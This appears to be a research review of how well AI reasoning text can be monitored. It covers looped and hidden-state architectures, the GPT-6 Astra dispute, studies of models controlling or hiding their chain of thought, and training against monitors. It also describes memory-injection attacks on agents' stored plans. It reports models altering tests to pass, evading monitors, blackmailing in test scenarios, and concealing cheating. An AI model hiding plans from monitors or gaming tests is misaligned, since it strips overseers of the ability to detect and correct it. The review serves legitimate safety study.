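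Wang and colleagues point out that the feedback does not change how total depth grows with the number of tokens written. In the example, the total is about 60,000 layer steps with or without it. But in the standard model, the chain of computation has to pass through a single token every 60 steps, whereas in the new design all 60,000 steps can run through the hidden states. The model could write a chain of thought that an overseer can read easily while a separate line of reasoning continues in its hidden states.

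The design could also save money, so a company might adopt it without wanting to hide anything. The feedback adds less than 1% to the computation for each token. In tests, models with 1 billion parameters that used the design matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning.

It is less clear how much hidden reasoning these models do. Training them on feedback over a whole text would be slow, so Wang and colleagues processed each text in up to three passes, which trains the feedback over only two token steps at a time. The feedback remained stable over 1,000 passes, but this does not show that the model had learned to carry a calculation that far. The shorter written reasoning fits with some of the work having moved into hidden states, but it does not show how long the hidden chains are.

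### The dispute over Astra

The limit became a public issue in September 2026. About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news outlet The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, argued that OpenAI was about to cross a safety redline by making its models harder to monitor.

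In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the AI researcher Raschka explains that a looped network sends each token's activations through the same layers more than once before producing the next token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model, runs its 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 layer steps. Ouro-Thinking, a model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Looping saves memory because the repeated layers share weights, but it takes about as much computation as running the same number of separate layers.

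Looping the 60-layer model twice would raise the number of reasoning steps it can do without writing anything down from 60 to 120. That is a much smaller change than feeding hidden states from one token to the next, because the chain of reasoning still has to pass through a token after 120 steps. However, a developer can add loops to make the model deeper without making it larger.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That limit rules out a design like the full-bandwidth transformer running over a long text, but it doesn't rule out looping. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, though he notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He attributes most of Astra's performance to better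 training methods and data.

Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak, which asked developers to test how monitorable their models are and publish the results. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki had warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored, and that the EU's code of practice for AI developers has them report such results to the EU's AI Office.

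Tests of what Astra could do without reasoning text seemed to contradict the reassurance about depth. A model's no-reasoning time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks that the model can complete with 50% success when it has to answer immediately. In an outside test, Astra's horizon was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessors.

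One of several reasons the statement about depth and the test result can both be true is that Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, while the test compared it with more recent models. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that those models were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4.

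The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of the depth a network needs. A person adding up 64 numbers does 63 additions in a row, and 256 numbers take about four times as long. A network that adds pairs in parallel needs six rounds for 64 numbers and eight for 256. If a task allows this much parallel work, a fourfold increase in the time horizon may require only slightly more depth.

A model can also complete longer chains of unwritten steps by using the same layers more reliably. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the model completes a chain of six or seven steps about half the time. At 97.4%, it completes a chain of about 26 steps half the time. The chain would be four times as long without extra layers, as long as it still fits in the existing ones.

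OpenAI attributed Astra's lower monitorability to its greater capability, and denied that architectural changes or direct pressure on the chain of thought had caused it. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with added depth being a significant factor. Outsiders cannot settle the question while OpenAI keeps the architecture secret. Settling it would require training models that differ only in depth and comparing how well they reason without writing the steps down.

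### What makes unwritten reasoning stronger

Two months later, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). The study examined two properties relevant to monitoring. The first is how well a model performs without a chain of thought. The second is controllability, which is how well a model can deliberately shape its reasoning text, for instance to hide something from a monitor.

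Pachocki and colleagues found that some changes to the architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before developers train it to follow instructions or reason. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. They conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

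The finding about architecture makes OpenAI's earlier denial harder to accept without details of the design, though it does not establish what happened in Astra. The finding also shows that depth is only part of the explanation.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering this number is the main aim of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

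People leave much of their reasoning out of what they write, so a model plausibly has to get better at unwritten reasoning to get better at predicting text. A textbook may give the answer to an exercise without showing the steps, and a programmer may fix a bug without explaining how they found it. To predict such text well, a model has to work out the missing steps in its layers or recall the result.

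*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with how well later versions perform without a chain of thought. The correlation could have other explanations, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. But if the relationship is causal, it is harder to deal with than a change of architecture, because a company can decide against feeding hidden states forward but can hardly stop improving its models' predictions and stay competitive. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-reasoning time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

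The evidence on how well models can control their chains of thought has changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to do so even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with further training after pretraining. The November study found that reinforcement learning, which is a large part of that further training, can instead increase control. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, so developers cannot assume that more training will keep the chain of thought faithful to the model's reasoning.

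Neither property measures monitorability directly, because a model may still write out reasoning it could do silently, and may have no incentive to disguise its reasoning even if it could. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a broader assessment by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, points the same way. It reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening in the frontier models the institute tests before release, some faster than expected.

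### Which plans still have to be written

Depth limits what a model can calculate much more than what it can recall. A coding model can recall the four steps of the calendar repair without working them out. It can also recall a harmful plan that appears in its training data, such as a well-known way to weaken a password check. Training on long tasks adds to what the model can recall.

A standard transformer still has to write something down when a plan involves many steps that depend on one another and on unfamiliar facts. Suppose an agent were trying to hide a security flaw in the calendar program from the project's own tests and a particular reviewer. It would have to work out how the unfamiliar code handles dates, which cases the tests leave out, what change would exploit the gap, and how to make that change look like a repair. Each answer depends on the previous one. Current models probably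 could not do all of this in one pass, although no published test has measured this kind of task.

However, the written steps don't have to look like reasoning. An agent could run a command that lists the cases the tests cover, which would add the list to the context as ordinary output. The next call could use that list to choose the next command. Every stage of the reasoning would then pass through readable text, as the necessity argument requires, but the chain of thought might mention only leap years. An overseer could read the commands and their results but would have to infer their purpose.

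A model can follow a plan for a long time without a long chain of reasoning, because it can arrive at the same simple aim again at every call. Even over hundreds of tool calls, it would have to write down its reasoning only if a later decision depended on a long calculation that the rest of the text did not contain.

Standard transformers are becoming able to form a wider range of plans between one token and the next as they get deeper, use their layers better and learn more routines. Developers can track this by measuring no-reasoning horizons before each release. Feeding hidden states from one token to the next would be a more abrupt change, because the amount a model could work out without writing it down would then grow with the length of its output. An overseer could no longer expect a difficult plan to leave intermediate results in the text.

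## How much written reasoning tells an overseer

An agent that has to write down intermediate results may still leave out what a monitor is looking for. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how models learn to reason. Training shapes the chain of thought to help the model produce high-reward outputs. A monitor uses the same text to predict something about the model's behaviour, but training did not reward the model for including details useful only to the monitor.

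### Legible, complete, faithful and monitorable

Reasoning text is legible if a person can follow it, and complete if it contains the reasoning needed to reach the output. It is faithful if it reflects the real causes of the output. It is monitorable for a particular thing if a monitor can use it to detect that thing.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score written reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and on completeness, which they call coverage. When they encoded good reasoning as strings of letters and digits, its legibility score dropped sharply. Encoded text can still earn full marks for coverage, because someone who decoded it would find every step. When they deleted an important step, coverage fell, but the rest often stayed easy to read. Neither score measures faithfulness, because nobody can yet interpret a network's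 computation well enough to compare it with the text.

Suppose the agent repairing the calendar program cannot get a leap-year test to pass, so it changes the test's expected date. The overseer wants to know whether the agent has altered a test.

| What the agent writes | Legible | Complete | Faithful | Monitorable for altered tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't fix this, so I'll change the expected date to make the test pass" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
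| The same thought in a private code | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the monitor can decode it |
| "The expected date is a typing error, so I'll correct it", which the agent has made up | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An accurate account of the leap-year rules, with nothing about the test | Yes | No | Only in part | No |

An overseer who read the agent's invented explanation of a typing error would learn about the edit but be misled about whether the agent was cheating or had made an honest mistake. The same reasoning can therefore be monitorable for an action but not for the motive behind it.

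### Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative

Early studies mostly tested faithfulness. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* recounts that in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their reasoning. Later studies added a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is A", and counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the model did not mention it.

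*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. It argues that a network's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account, so any readable version will omit something. On this view, many accounts judged unfaithful are only incomplete.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful in this sense. It repeated the hint experiments with hints too complicated for a model to use without written reasoning. The models almost always showed in their text that they were using the hint. Even when a model did not acknowledge a hint, another model could usually tell from the reasoning whether the first had used it.

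Emmons and colleagues also found favourable results for five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on difficult problems that the models solved correctly. Average legibility was between 97% and almost 100% of the maximum score, and average coverage was between 95% and 99%. Another model did the scoring. The test gave the models no reason to hide their reasoning, so the scores describe reasoning under ordinary conditions, which the researchers distinguish from tests against a model that is trying to evade a monitor.

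*Monitoring Monitorability*, which measures detection directly, found that monitors did better with the chain of thought than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks. Models most need written reasoning on hard tasks, so the reasoning is not always more useful to a monitor when the model needs it more.

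### How well models control their reasoning text

A model that could fully control its written reasoning could use it to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested this ability in 13 models. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The frontier models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

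*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning only 5% of the time. One such instruction was to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". The models tested often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. They were better at following instructions about their final answers.

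Following such instructions is only a proxy for hiding a plan. A model might be unable to avoid a common word but able to leave out an incriminating sentence, or the reverse. OpenAI treated the test as an early warning and began publishing the results for new models.

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a warning sign. When its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about that reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described a quiet room and still gave the right answer. The question asked for the name of a historical official, which a model can probably recall without reasoning, so the example does not show that Astra can hide a long calculation.

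Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody asked it to hide anything. It wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, so its text often lacked the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, Astra was still harder to monitor, but by much less. In a few tests, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reason it gave seemed unrelated to the change.

Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. Monitors that could see its actions caught far more sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning it needed for a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

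Astra's lower monitorability weakens one way to check its aims. It is not evidence that those aims are worse, since Astra respected security and safety limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI also found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. In March, OpenAI had reported that such training cut a small open model's control score to less than a tenth of its starting value.

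### A diagnosis that required reasoning

According to the argument from necessity, a model must reveal its reasoning when it cannot reach the answer without writing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, October 2026) tests this on difficult classification tasks. In one, a model must identify which of ten thyroid conditions a patient has from up to 22 facts, including age, sex, medication and laboratory results.

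Bürger and colleagues first checked whether the model needed its reasoning by forcing it to answer immediately. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the probability of the correct diagnosis was then below 1%. In these cases the model could not have worked out the diagnosis first and written a justification afterwards.

They then removed one fact from the patient's record and compared the results over a thousand or more samples. Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the share without it. The fact must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

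R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If a model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, R is 0.2. The true fraction may be higher, because the model may also have used the patient's sex in cases it could have solved without that information.

Another model read the reasoning behind each correct answer and judged whether it used the fact. Repeating the fact from the patient's record did not count. If π is the share of correct answers whose reasoning used the fact, the monitorability score is

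M = min(1, π / R).

In the example, if the model used the patient's sex in the reasoning for 5% of its correct answers, M would be 0.25. A score below 1 means the model mentions the influence less often than it must have occurred.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses that required reasoning. An entry called "query on thyroxine", which concerns treatment with a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. Both had scores close to zero, because the model almost never wrote that it was using them. The researchers also found clear failures for age and sex in a second medical task with 48 possible conditions, but no statistically significant failure when the model had to guess an athlete's sport.

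One possible explanation is that the model needed the reasoning for other parts of the diagnosis and used the patient's sex only at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues left the patient's sex out of the prompt and found the earliest point in the reasoning at which the model had settled on an answer. At that point, they added the patient's sex to the prompt but kept the earlier reasoning and its activations fixed. This had only about 7% of the effect on the answer that including the patient's sex from the start had. For the thyroxine entry, the figure was about 14%.

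Most of the influence therefore worked through the reasoning, though the model hardly ever mentioned it. Written reasoning that is necessary for a calculation may not be monitorable, because the text can carry the effect of a fact without naming it. For example, normal laboratory values can differ between men and women. A model may compare a woman's result with the correct range for women and write only that the result is high.

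This would be sound medicine, and a doctor might write the same note. But an overseer checking whether a system treats men and women differently could not rely on the text. Bürger and colleagues also suggest two less benign explanations. The patient's sex may shift many small judgements towards a diagnosis, or the model may reason about the patient's sex internally without writing that reasoning down. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

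The results come from four models with at most 31 billion parameters, on harmless tasks. They also depend on the assumption that a fact with a measurable effect was important enough for a monitorable text to mention. But a fact could raise p₁ by repeatedly tipping close decisions without being a main reason for any of them.

### Whether the result extends to deliberate plans

A deliberate plan usually takes more steps than a bias. A patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without any step being mainly about sex, whereas hiding a security flaw in unfamiliar code takes several steps devoted to the concealment. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable once what the overseer is looking for requires enough consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it. They think an earlier study by Google DeepMind researchers, which found almost perfect monitorability, very likely tested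 reasoning that met this condition. They make exceptions for models that write illegibly, have strong control over their reasoning text, or have had training pressure applied to that text.

A comment on the LessWrong post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* similarly argues that the hidden reasoning in the hint experiments was so short that it could easily happen within a forward pass. The commenter has more hope for written reasoning on harder problems, such as working out how to behave during training to avoid being modified.

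Developers already depend on this distinction. According to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum post about reasoning in hidden states, the most important argument in current risk reports is that models cannot yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. That argument depends heavily on models having to discuss the details of the sabotage in their chain of thought.

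The diagnosis study does not refute this claim, but it shows that the harmful part of the task must be hard for the claim to hold, not just the task as a whole. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons at length about a programming problem, realises that it cannot solve it, and writes the expected test results directly into the program. The decision to cheat may not require written reasoning, even though the problem does. A monitor reading several pages about leap years could likewise miss the calendar agent's decision to alter a test.

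A harmful aim can also act like a bias. An agent that favours passing tests over fixing bugs might lean slightly towards passing in each doubtful case, without planning to cheat. That preference might not appear in its reasoning, even if the reasoning is long, readable and necessary for the task. The evidence that monitoring works is therefore stronger for elaborate schemes than for a consistent bias across many ordinary decisions.

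### Cutting, altering and replacing the reasoning

An overseer can establish that a chain of thought caused what came next by changing it, but not just by reading it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler. They found that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. The models they tested predate current ones, which developers train to reason at length.

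Bürger and colleagues also cut reasoning short at 20 points along each text. They cite several 2026 studies in which models often settled on an answer well before they stopped writing. Deleting the last part of such a text would change little, and an overseer who read only that part might mistake a later justification for the cause of the decision.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied edits to the reasoning of models acting as agents, including in scenarios where a model may blackmail someone. They had the model write many alternative continuations from a given point, rather than inserting sentences of their own. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail someone. A monitor would flag these sentences, and they would help it predict blackmail if they often came before it, but deleting them would not have prevented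 much blackmail.

By contrast, when the researchers removed a sentence that set out a plan, the model tended to write something similar later. When they kept resampling until the idea no longer returned, the effect on the outcome was large. A single deletion can therefore make a plan look unimportant because the model has restored it. If an overseer deletes "change the expected date" from the calendar agent's reasoning, the failing test is still in the context and may lead the agent to the same idea again.

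Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten edits had smaller and less stable effects than text the model had produced itself. An inserted sentence may be one the model would never write, and a model that has learned to check its work, as DeepSeek-R1 did, may correct it as a mistake. A weak response to an edit can therefore mean either that the written reasoning has little effect on the model's output or that the model corrected the edit.

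An influence that someone edits out of the text can also return. The network recomputes its activations from the whole context, so a fact in the prompt can affect how it processes every word of the replacement text. For this reason, Bürger and colleagues had to freeze the activations as well as the words. An overseer who edits only the text does not prevent this effect.

These results support editing written reasoning as a test of whether it matters, provided that the overseer repeats the test and uses plausible replacements. They give less support to editing as a way of controlling an agent.

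### Turning latent reasoning back into text

Some models reason in hidden states instead of words (latent reasoning), so a monitor has no chain of thought to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) examines how much a monitor can recover by translating these states into text. It compares ordinary written reasoning with two kinds of latent reasoning, all in a 1-billion-parameter model.

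The monitor had to detect whether a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Ferreira and colleagues trained the models to rely on hints because some had not done so on their own. They scored the monitor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen case where the model relied on the hint above one where it did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Translating hidden states into readable text worked well in mathematics. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to a hidden state and lists the highest-scoring words or numbers. These lists were noisy but often included numbers from the calculation. A monitor trained on them could detect reliance on the hint about as well as one that read ordinary written reasoning.

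Translation did not help with questions about everyday knowledge. One translator produced a phrase beginning with "People" for every hidden state. Written reasoning gave the monitor no advantage on these questions either, because a model can find plausible support for almost any answer. In mathematics, when the model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted the last step of its written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On the everyday questions, the answer was missing from the written reasoning 26% of the time when the model relied on the hint and 7% when it did not.

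Ferreira and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with text from unrelated questions whenever the model had relied on a hint. This created an obvious mismatch between reasoning and answer, and the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The monitor had been detecting such mismatches more than any admission that the model had used a hint. An agent that wrote a false account consistent with its answer would not give the monitor this signal.

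Probes on the activations at the answer did best for most tasks and types of reasoning, so the information can sometimes be recovered without the text. But the probes had learned from labelled examples of one known behaviour, and some did much worse on a new set of everyday questions, with the score falling to 0.53 for one type of latent reasoning. Readable text is most valuable when an overseer is looking for an unfamiliar plan, because there are no labelled examples to train a probe on.

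### Why training against a monitor can hide a plan

If developers penalise a model during training for bad reasoning that a monitor finds, they may remove the evidence without removing the behaviour, because the penalty depends on what the monitor detects.

Suppose a coding agent passes its tests with probability 0.6 when it works honestly and 0.9 when it cheats. It gets a reward of 1 for passing and loses 0.5 if the monitor flags its reasoning. If the monitor flags openly described cheating 90% of the time, the average reward for it is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, less than the 0.6 for honest work. If the monitor flags concealed cheating only 10% of the time, the average reward for that is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, more than either. Training therefore favours concealment if the model ever tries it. But if the model can only cheat successfully by writing out its cheating, honest work has the highest average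 reward, and the same penalty discourages cheating, as the developers intended.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, an OpenAI speaker describes work by his colleague Bowen Baker, which found that rewarding a model through a monitor of its reasoning makes the model harder to monitor. Anwar and colleagues produced an example by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible tests on programming problems while evading a monitor. The model often failed hidden tests, which showed that it had not solved the problem, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of these cases by reading the model's reasoning.

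Developers can keep the reasoning from the system that assigns rewards, but this gives only partial protection against concealment. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on outputs can still make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may also start to produce safe-looking reasoning. Such reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning before it. The study introduces countermeasures that made models easier to monitor and improved their task performance compared with ordinary training.

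Companies have also exposed reasoning to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case at OpenAI where the affected grader handled 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear effect on its monitorability score, and the reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the concern. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models.

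The rest of the concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million of all trajectories, and the grader gave it a lower score only then. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in its other reasoning or its monitorability score. The reviewer considered such suppression unlikely, at perhaps 3%, and thought the model would probably still reveal a harmful action while planning it. But if it did happen, developers would lose an early sign that the model had the wrong aims.

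*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours more openness to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour because such training can produce good behaviour, though the post accepts that it also partly selects for hidden misbehaviour. The balance between these effects depends on how easily the model can conceal what it does, and Astra's results suggest that concealment is getting easier for tasks that need little reasoning.

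### Training for informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding a model for reasoning that carries more information about its output. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor would miss.

For each prompt x, the model writes several pairs of reasoning z and output o. The training then measures how probable each output is after its own reasoning and after the reasoning from the other attempts. With n attempts, the reward for attempt i is

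rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output and the sum runs over all n reasoning texts. If an output is equally probable after every text, the reasoning makes no difference and the reward is zero. If its probability is 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.3 on average, the reward is positive. The method concentrates on the least informative texts, so that a model cannot do well by improving only those that were already clear.

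A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, but not for changing the reasoning itself.

They applied the method to the model that had learned to evade a monitor.

| Model | Cheating that the monitor caught | Other solutions it wrongly flagged |
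|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Retrained without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Retrained with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Longer reasoning explains little of the improvement. When the researchers simply rewarded length until the texts were about as long, the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating. The model retrained with the penalty also solved more problems properly than the one retrained without it.

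In another experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to shorten its reasoning, which lowered its scores for legibility and coverage. Retraining the most compressed version recovered 56% of the loss on a set of difficult science questions while keeping 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% on a broader set of questions and 24% on competition mathematics. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability across three kinds of damaged model.

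The method can improve monitorability in two ways. In what Anwar and colleagues call revelation, the model behaves as before but exposes its strategy. In replacement, it changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. The reward favours neither, so an overseer cannot tell from a higher monitoring score alone whether the model has given up a bad plan or begun to write it down.

The reward also measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output, not about what caused it. A model could write a detailed argument that makes its diagnosis easy to predict and still leave out the influence of the patient's sex. Anwar and colleagues report that their gains came with more faithful reasoning, so the two may often improve together. But after the retraining that kept false alarms low, the monitor still missed about 63% of the cheating.

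## Plans kept in files, memory and messages between agents

An agent that works for hours or days needs a plan that lasts longer than one stretch of reasoning. The agent's software has to store that plan outside the model and return it to the context in later calls. Anyone who can read the stored plan may be able to understand it, and write access may be enough to change what the agent does.

### How a plan outlasts one call

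The simplest place to keep a plan is a file, such as the calendar agent's saved list of steps. An agent may also write its notes as programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, when it could run code, wrote planners, search programs and lasting notes for each puzzle game it played.

The scaffold keeps long-term memory across sessions and draws on it when a new task begins. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. Factual memory holds information such as a user's preferences, experience memory records past actions and their results, and procedural memory holds steps for a type of task. Procedural memory is the closest to a stored plan, because the agent loads the steps and follows them. Some agents write these procedures without being told to. After one successful repair, the calendar agent might save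 its steps and reuse them for every later bug involving dates.

A plan can also survive in the summary that replaces a full context during what developers call compaction. The agent loses anything the summary omits unless it saved that information elsewhere. Some agents also write these summaries to long-term memory. Dash and colleagues point out that summarising instructions usually don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so a claim from a web page can later look like the agent's own conclusion.

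The company that runs the model (the provider) can also make the model's reasoning from earlier calls available to later ones. OpenAI does this with an encrypted block that it returns to Codex. The business or developer that builds an agent on the model (the deployer) may therefore store a plan and send it back with every call without being able to read it.

| Store | Provider | Deployer | User |
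|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and to-do files | Receives the text when the model reads or writes it | Can read files on its own systems | Can read files in folders the user controls |
| Long-term memory | Receives the entries that enter the context | Can usually read it, because the scaffold manages it | Can read it if it is on the user's computer or the deployer displays it |
| Summary of a full context | Can read it | Can read plain text but not an encrypted summary | Can read plain text if the deployer displays it |
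| Retained reasoning | Can read it | Gets a summary at most | Gets a summary at most |

A business that runs an open model on its own computers is both provider and deployer, so it can read all four.

### Visible notes and retained reasoning in ARC-AGI-3

Results from ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much an agent can gain from a better way to store information. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

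ARC Prize tested Astra with two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model chooses which notes to carry forward, and the testers can read them. The other summarises long runs and keeps the model's reasoning between requests in a form the testers cannot see, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the other.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Retained reasoning and summaries |
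|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. When both scaffolds use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The gap cannot be attributed to retained reasoning alone, because the second scaffold also changed how the agent handled a long history, and ARC Prize gives no score for either feature by itself.

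OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the two settings enabled, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore lost its earlier plans and some of the observations behind them. When its reasoning was retained, the model spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies, but OpenAI did not publish a separate score for that change.

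Retained reasoning does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting turns private reasoning off, there was little to retain. Better handling of the history probably produced much of the gain. Testing each feature separately at every effort level would show how much each contributes.

Deployers have a strong commercial reason to use the scaffold whose plans they cannot read. Astra's best run with that scaffold cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best standard run. On games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the unreadable one. OpenAI recommends both features to developers, but a deployer who wants to monitor the retained reasoning has to rely on OpenAI.

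Even the notes that testers could see were sometimes hard to follow. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. Someone who knows the game can decode this line, but a reviewer with only the notes would struggle.

### Inserting steps into a stored plan

Storing a plan also creates a risk that an attacker will edit it. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested this on two web agents that used GPT-4o. Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of steps and reviews progress after each one. Browser-use has no separate planner and chooses each action from the user's goal and the stored history.

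The attacker in these tests could add text to the stored plan or history, but could not change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. Such access is realistic for some agents, because many store their plans and histories on the user's device or with an outside company. Patlan and colleagues cite a publicly accessible database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that contained chat histories.

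The Agent-E test used 15 tasks for each of the attacker's four aims, with five runs per task. When the inserted step matched the subject of the task, the agent expressed the attacker's chosen opinion in 94.7% of runs and promoted the attacker's product in 78.7%. It gave a false answer to a factual question in only 18.7%, perhaps because the web pages it visited contradicted the plan. Steps unrelated to the task never made it reveal private data, but the most effective insertions did so in 53.3% of runs.

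The planner rejected steps that were clearly out of place. But it had no record of who had written each step, so it could only judge each one by whether it seemed plausible. A person approving the plan would face the same problem.

Patlan and colleagues then tested defences on 45 web tasks in which the attacker wanted the user's name, address and date of birth. Without defences, attacks through web pages and attacks on the stored plan or history both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The defences, which marked outside content as data and added safety rules to the system prompt, sharply reduced the success of attacks through web pages. But the best attacks on the stored plan or history still succeeded 46% of the time against Agent-E and 63% against Browser-use. Marking outside content does not help when the attacker's text arrives as part of the agent's own plan.

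Patlan and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the store itself, so that outsiders cannot alter it. Designs such as CaMeL need this protection too.

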